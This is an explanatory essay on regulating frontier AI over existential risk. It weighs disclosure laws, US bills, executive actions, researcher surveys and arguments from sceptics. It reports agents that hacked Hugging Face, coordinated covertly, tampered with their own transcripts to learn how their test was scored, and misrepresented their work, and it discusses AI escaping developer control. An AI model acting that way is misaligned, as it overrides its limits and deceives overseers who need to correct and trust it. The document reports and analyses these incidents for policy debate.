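# Regulating AI to Manage Existential Risk, and Whether Disclosure Is a Sufficient Start

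## The two questions, and where US law stands

Generative AI, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. Many of these models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Some of their developers think later versions could go very badly wrong. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a "really, really" bad outcome at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). As of early December 2026, no US federal statute sets binding safety rules for the companies that train frontier models, and Congress is arguing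 over what the first one should contain.

That argument contains two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity is a sound reason to regulate the companies that build it. The second is whether a federal law should begin with disclosure, a legal duty to publish information or report it to the government, or whether disclosure alone does too little.

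The answer to one question does not settle the other. Someone who fears extinction may find disclosure far too weak; Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. But people who think the fear absurd may still want companies to report what goes wrong. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Donald Trump in September called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A month later Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's AI task force, explained why it was considering mandatory incident reports. His example, in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), was a set of incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website.

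### Two meanings of "sufficient start"

"Disclosure is a sufficient start" can mean that disclosure is a good first step, which Congress should require now and add to as it learns more. It can also mean that disclosure is enough by itself. On that view, once companies publish their safety plans and report their accidents, pressure from customers, courts, investors and the press will make them manage the risk, and Congress need not do more.

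Defending disclosure as a first step takes very different evidence from defending it as the whole regime. A first step only has to do some good, impose a tolerable burden, and not make later steps harder. Anyone who defends disclosure as the whole regime must show that published information keeps the danger low even though no official can order a company to hold a model back. A senator who wants to "start with transparency" and a campaigner who objects that transparency cannot stop a reckless release are answering different questions, so both may be right, and they might vote for the same bill.

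The distinction no longer holds under two conditions. The first is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). Under a clause like that, whatever Congress enacts first is the only regulation of development while the clause lasts, even if its sponsors intend to add more. The second condition is that dangerous models arrive before Congress returns to the subject, in which case the first step will have been the only one. Much of the disagreement over disclosure is therefore about how long the second step would take.

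### Which systems, and which dangers

Lawmakers who worry about disasters rarely write their bills around "generative" AI. The term is too broad, since it includes apps that draw cartoon portraits. It also emphasizes what a system can produce rather than what it does. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, in July 2026, the harm came from the agents' actions and had little to do with the text or images they could produce.

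Most frontier statutes and bills instead begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. Compute is a practical legal test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, an inspector can check it against hardware and electricity records, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Lawmakers then usually add a test of company size, so that the heavier duties fall on firms that can afford lawyers and safety staff. The June discussion draft set the size threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

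Both tests are proxies and can miss dangerous models. Training methods improve, so a model below the line may come to match an older one above it, and a small company can in principle build something dangerous. A law can instead define systems by what they can do, as Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, do in their bill to ban superintelligence. Their criteria, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises, include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. These criteria are closer to the actual worry, but a developer can confirm such abilities only by testing a model that already exists, which is late if the danger begins inside the laboratory.

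The danger people argue about also differs from the danger the statutes define. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or its control over its future. American statutes and bills mostly address catastrophic risk, typically the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Extinction would far exceed the threshold for deaths, so a law on catastrophic risk literally covers it. The two risks also overlap in practice, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, or that can escape its developer's control, is a concern at either scale. A company that must test for catastrophic risk will therefore collect much of the evidence relevant to existential risk.

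Even so, a law written for catastrophes can fail to cover existential risks. If companies and governments gradually handed decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take them back, that would be an existential loss without a "single incident". Fines and incident reports are also of limited use, because they work by penalizing someone for a disaster or helping people learn from it, and extinction would leave nobody to penalize or to learn. The scale of the harm matters too. Many industries already run a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that kills 50 people, but the same chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of eight million deaths, so a safety plan that is reasonable for the first risk may be far too weak for the second. Whether a law covers existential risk therefore depends more on its duties than on its definition, and above all on whether those duties apply before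 release, while a company is still using the model internally.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments have a range of tools between doing nothing and prohibition. Each has at least one American example, in force or on paper.

| Instrument | What a company must do | American example, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Nothing enforceable; it can keep the promise or drop it | White House accord |
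| Disclosure | Publish its safety framework (how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) and report serious incidents, while choosing its own level of safety | California's SB 53, in force |
| Independent audit | Let an outside body check whether it follows its framework, or whether the framework is good enough | Illinois law, annual audits from 2028 |
| Safety standard | Meet a level of safety that the government sets | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
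| Emergency order | Suspend or restrict a model that the government finds to pose an imminent danger | FRONTIER Act, bill |
| Licensing | Get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model | MONITOR Act, bill |
| Ban | Refrain from building or releasing the system at all | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill |

The binding rules are state laws. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, contrasts them with a federal approach that has largely favoured voluntary safeguards. Tam also cites New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

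The table ranks the instruments by how much they restrict a company's freedom, but a more restrictive instrument does not always provide more safety. A licence protects nobody if officials grant it to every applicant. An emergency order is of little use if the government never learns of the emergency, which is one reason even people who want strong powers also want disclosure. We also can't tell from what a duty requires whether it is binding. The White House accord, for example, provides for external audits, but only as a promise.

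Legislators also combine the tools. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that go well beyond disclosure. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to federal standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

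### The federal position in early December 2026

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The existing federal measures are an executive order, an accord and a task force.

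Trump signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cybersecurity and national security and contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. It instructs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected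 a May draft that would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

Sources disagree about how voluntary the scheme is in practice. In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government gives approvals. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If this is right, the power comes from informal pressure, since the order itself confers none. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains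 hidden*, 2026). One feature reported that month was an exemption for open models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). The scheme therefore gives officials information from companies, but the public sees very little of it.

The accord followed on 29 September, when executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed a single page with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The summary mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these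 steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies that signed the accord had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No law requires the companies to meet these deadlines.

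Clayton's task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. So even an administration that prefers self-policing is discussing a narrow form of compulsory disclosure. It is unclear whether anyone in government could make good use of the reports. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

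The new Congress takes office in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI helped produce that result. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is a weak mandate for existential-risk law, though, because the poll question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for their use of power and water.

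The majorities are large but do not let Democrats legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the party has. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would leave Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. A frontier AI law therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The White House's March legislative framework covered children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to the Associated Press, but not catastrophic risk. Of the three leading proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not signed on to her revision. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would displace stronger state laws, but lawmakers as a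 whole have not settled whether to preempt them.

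## The case for regulating AI because of existential risk

Governments inspect nuclear reactors and approve drugs before anyone is hurt, because the people at risk did not agree to the gamble and nobody could properly compensate them if it failed. People who want to regulate AI on grounds of existential risk apply the same reasoning to frontier models, with far more at stake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

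1. Several companies are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most work.
2. Nobody can yet assure the public that such systems would stay under human control.
3. If control failed badly enough, people could not get it back.
4. The company responsible would bear only a sliver of the loss, so it will accept more risk than the public would.
5. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
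6. Fines and damages come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is extinction.
7. So the government should act before the harm.

The claims about what companies are building, whether anyone can control it and how rivals behave are empirical. The claim of irreversibility is partly empirical, because extinction is permanent by definition but a loss of control might not lead to it. The claims about a company's share of the loss and about fines mostly follow from how companies and courts work. The conclusion also assumes that a law would lower the risk, a premise that advocates often leave out.

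### What the companies are building

It is fairly clear that some AI companies want to build superintelligence that improves itself. A startup called Recursive advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complaining that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

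It is harder to tell how close they are. Chan, Winter and colleagues collect the evidence on one route, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models, and scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic supplied both figures. The systems still sometimes disobey instructions or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

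Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" for a compression of years of AI progress into months or less. If AI systems could do all the research that goes into better AI software, each improvement would give a company more and faster automated researchers, who would then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or fizzles out depends largely on how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

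Researchers summarise that balance in a number, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. If r is below 1, the new researchers can't keep up with the harder problems and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r held at those values and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

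Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and nobody knows whether those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the most extreme case, growth that heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models implied, because the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord also identifies slower kinds of growth that would still be faster than exponential.

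*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies. Company staff may see more of the relevant evidence, or people who expect explosive growth may choose to work where they think it will happen.

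People could lose control of an AI system even if it were developed gradually, so the case for regulation doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. An explosion would mainly strengthen the claim that government has to act beforehand. If Congress needs two years to pass a bill, it could respond to steady progress, but not to several years of progress in one summer.

### Whether people could keep control

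The second premise is only that nobody can yet give an assurance of control, and someone can accept that while thinking that control will probably hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the much stronger claim that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, "everyone dies". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives two of his reasons: engineers cannot inspect the plans of a system they have grown through training, and the goals they train into it may not last once it can rewrite itself. An advocate of regulation can doubt his conclusion and still want a company to answer those two points before it proceeds.

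Chan and colleagues describe how people might lose control of AI. As people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could then corrupt the successors it helps to build. It could also break out of its test environment and keep running on computers its developer does not own. People could also lose control more slowly, without any system escaping. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with societal-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI and are "handing over more and more power to it".

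Companies hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Chan and colleagues say nobody can yet do this reliably, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs and the British government published. The report is also one of their sources for the claim that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Several people worked on both documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

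Part of this risk has now been observed in real incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to complete their tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators found that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the barriers meant to prevent one failed. The incident was a loss of control on a small scale, and it shows that AI agents can do things nobody told them to do.

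The Hugging Face attack doesn't demonstrate an existential threat. To pose one, systems would have to keep operating after their developer tried to shut them down, and hold out against governments and other companies while doing harm on a scale that no cyberattack has approached. The attack served a narrow purpose, and Hugging Face contained it. That is only partly reassuring, because the company had to use another AI model, from the developer Z.ai, to do what people could not, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that "the risk from present models is low" but that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%.

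The gap between those two judgments depends on how fast capabilities grow. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. In one case, AI systems also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. These results make the early steps of the story more credible, since a misbehaving agent is more dangerous if it is competent, but they don't measure the later steps. AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and society would then have more time to respond.

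Developers can also learn from small failures. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and a developer can study an escaped agent in the same way. This works only as long as every failure is small enough to survive, so the case for regulation depends heavily on the claim that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible.

### Why the companies' own caution may fall short

Executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their own loss would be a small part of the total. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Leaving aside their own lives, its shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable to them. If we value each of eight billion lives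 at only $1 million, the expected loss to the public is $8 trillion.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. No company could pay for an existential catastrophe, but courts can make companies pay heavily for smaller accidents, and insurers might then insist on better controls. This would reduce existential risk to the extent that the same precautions prevent both these accidents and an existential catastrophe. However, a court can't collect more than a company owns, so once the damages would exceed the company's assets, liability gives it no added incentive to avoid even greater harm.

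Some people who fear that AI could cause extinction still build it. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes "but they are locked in a race". A company that pauses may lose customers, investors and staff, and the danger hardly falls if its rivals carry on. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. WLRN reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. If the race argument is right, such calls make sense, because a rule that slows every company leaves each in the same position relative to the others.

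The kind of rule needed depends on the kind of race the companies are in. If each company would gladly slow down once it was sure the others would too, a shared pledge with a reliable way to check it might be enough. But if each would prefer to keep going at full speed while the others slow down, any pledge will collapse unless somebody can enforce it. The September statements fit the first description, although an executive risks very little by saying that he would slow down if everyone else did. Over 1,250 AI researchers, many of them at the leading companies, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Information Age.

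SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop. If he is right, the race premise is weaker than companies suggest. I doubt this would help opponents of regulation, though, because a company that could stop but chooses to continue is the kind a law would have to restrain.

For a cautious government, the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Congress could not undo such a loss, whereas it can repeal a needless rule and reverse much of the harm, although not the deaths of patients who were waiting for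 a drug that faster AI might have found. Irreversibility doesn't justify acting on a bare possibility, however, because people can imagine how almost any invention might end the world.

### What AI researchers think the chances are

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that hundreds of prominent people signed it. The statement is the best-known sign that experts take the possibility seriously, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It made the worry respectable, but it contained no probability, date or policy, and because the signatories selected themselves, it didn't show how many researchers shared the worry.

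Surveys do better on that point. The research project AI Impacts has run four since 2016 and released the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, in December 2024, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

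The question included permanent disempowerment, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of extinction alone. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the developments of 2025 and 2026.

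The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In the same survey, the median forecast gave an even chance by 2042 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2098 that every occupation can be automated, though the two questions sound alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting such systems, which makes it hard to know how much to trust their forecasts.

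A rival survey appears to tell a different story. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 and found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them. Another 4% named alignment and control, while 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. They criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast at all, since a demand for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. But the results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about the misuse they expect to see next year. (That would be a slightly odd ordering of worries, but people rank risks that way all the time.)

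Together, the surveys show that many researchers think the risk is far from negligible. They don't measure the risk itself, and people disagree about whether such estimates can support law at all. The surveys also don't show that researchers want any particular law. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development would make researchers most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

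### From a real risk to a rule that reduces it

Someone could accept every premise so far and still reject a particular bill. A regulation reduces existential risk only if it requires something that makes AI safer and applies to the developers who create the danger.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody knows how to assure control. Inspectors can enforce a boiler code because engineers know how to build a safe boiler. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, a legislature cannot write the equivalent code. It can still require developers to investigate, disclose what they find, take partial precautions or wait. Greater pessimism about control therefore weakens the case for a technical standard and strengthens the case for delay.

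Some expert opinion supports partial precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. With business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities. The study defined a catastrophe as at least $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which is far below extinction. The experts were also judging what precautions would achieve, and a law might fail to produce those precautions.

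The harder condition to meet is making regulation reach far enough. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no company or country can solve the problem alone. A US law can bind American developers, but it can't directly govern a laboratory in China or recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks companies and countries might find a slowdown harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons.

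A law may still reduce the total risk even if some developers ignore it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing an existential disaster, for a total risk of about 4.9%. A law that cuts the risk at four of them to 0.1% lowers the total to about 1.4%, even if the fifth ignores it. But if the fifth takes advantage of its rivals' delay to rush into the lead, and its own risk rises to 5%, the total becomes about 5.4%, which is higher than it was without the law. Which outcome is more likely depends on how far behind the unregulated developers are and whether their governments would restrain them.

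This objection is stronger against a long national pause than against rules that barely slow anyone down. Requiring developers to secure their models against theft, for instance, may even prevent less careful developers from obtaining them. Chan and colleagues want governments to negotiate stricter limits with one another and prepare ways to verify compliance. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

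Chan and colleagues first suggest that governments require standard reports on how much AI research is done by AI, how people oversee it and what goes wrong. Developers use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, so much of the evidence about whether AI research is accelerating exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues don't think reports would be enough, because an intelligence explosion could happen too fast for ordinary lawmaking, so they also want governments to prepare ways to set conditions on further development and to pause particular research.

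## The case against basing AI law on existential risk

Some opponents of basing AI law on existential risk expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, while others think its developers exaggerate what it can do. They make four main objections, any of which someone can hold while rejecting the rest: that nobody knows the odds of extinction, that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary policy to cope, that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer, and that the alarm is false or serves the companies that raise it.

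### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to using extinction forecasts in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason, and that an extinction probability such as 10% is a reason only if somebody can explain where it came from.

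Forecasters usually start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Researchers have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is good evidence of whether people can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and politics.

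That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in predicting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38%.

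Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show why a track record can't establish whom to believe about very rare events. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so it rates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F and G disagree on only 1% of events. On those events, their average scores differ by roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, a standard way to grade forecasts. Across all events, G's average score is therefore worse by only about 0.0001, and luck moves the scores by far more than that. So it would take about a hundred million forecasts to establish that F is better, or about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

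*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful because they let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as economic effects. But skill at predicting those doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, for the reason G illustrates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against anyone who derives a policy from a single probability of doom. It also applies to the survey medians, since averaging guesses doesn't help if the guessers share a bias. It is much weaker against regulation in general. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they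 know what would increase it. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. *Radical Optionality*, a report on governing AI under uncertainty, treats deep uncertainty as a reason for governments to start building the capacity to oversee AI now.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the numbers. Drug regulators start from the opposite presumption and make companies show that their products are safe. Forecasting can't settle which presumption is right. The sceptical forecasts still imply a large expected death toll, since a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of about 30 million deaths.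 Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even 0.38% may be a vast overestimate.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. Researchers may invent new AI methods quickly, but companies must then build products from them, and people and organisations must learn to use those products. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds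 of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also gives people time to catch faults. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because astronomers had seven years to finish measuring and nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

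"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policymakers face a dilemma. Nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models, might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure. The paper favours resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

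The economy has so far behaved roughly as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs, since American unemployment was still below 5%, but disagreed about safety. He argued that AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee, so the government may have to stop companies from selling the models.

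Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale that no person could match, and it became mainly a defensive tool. They also doubt that governments can contain AI as they have tried to contain nuclear weapons, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. If freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, they argue, restrictions give governments a few months at most, which should be used to protect hospitals, schools and power grids and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

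The argument for resilience is a good one for cyberattacks, since a hospital can restore its records afterward, but it is much less complete for extinction, since recovery requires survivors. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs, which is partly why restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

Narayanan has since said more clearly where the theory might fail. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, the loop that Chan and colleagues describe. In September he responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, writing that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software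 teams already have AI write almost all their code, but they still need people and release products only moderately faster.

Narayanan sees the remaining human work as a safeguard because it gives people chances to notice problems. He worries that "full" recursive self-improvement would remove those chances, and calls it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Chan and colleagues, who are far more worried than he is, also want governments to monitor the automation of AI research. The two sides still disagree about how near the danger is, but they now partly agree on what regulators should focus on.

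### Whether to regulate models or their uses

Since 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that safety is not a property of a model. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is marketing shoes or stealing passwords. Refusing all such requests would make it useless, but accepting them would help the thief. In the 2025 essay they conclude that the main defences belong "downstream", where an attack takes place, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. On this view a law should mostly govern what people do with AI.

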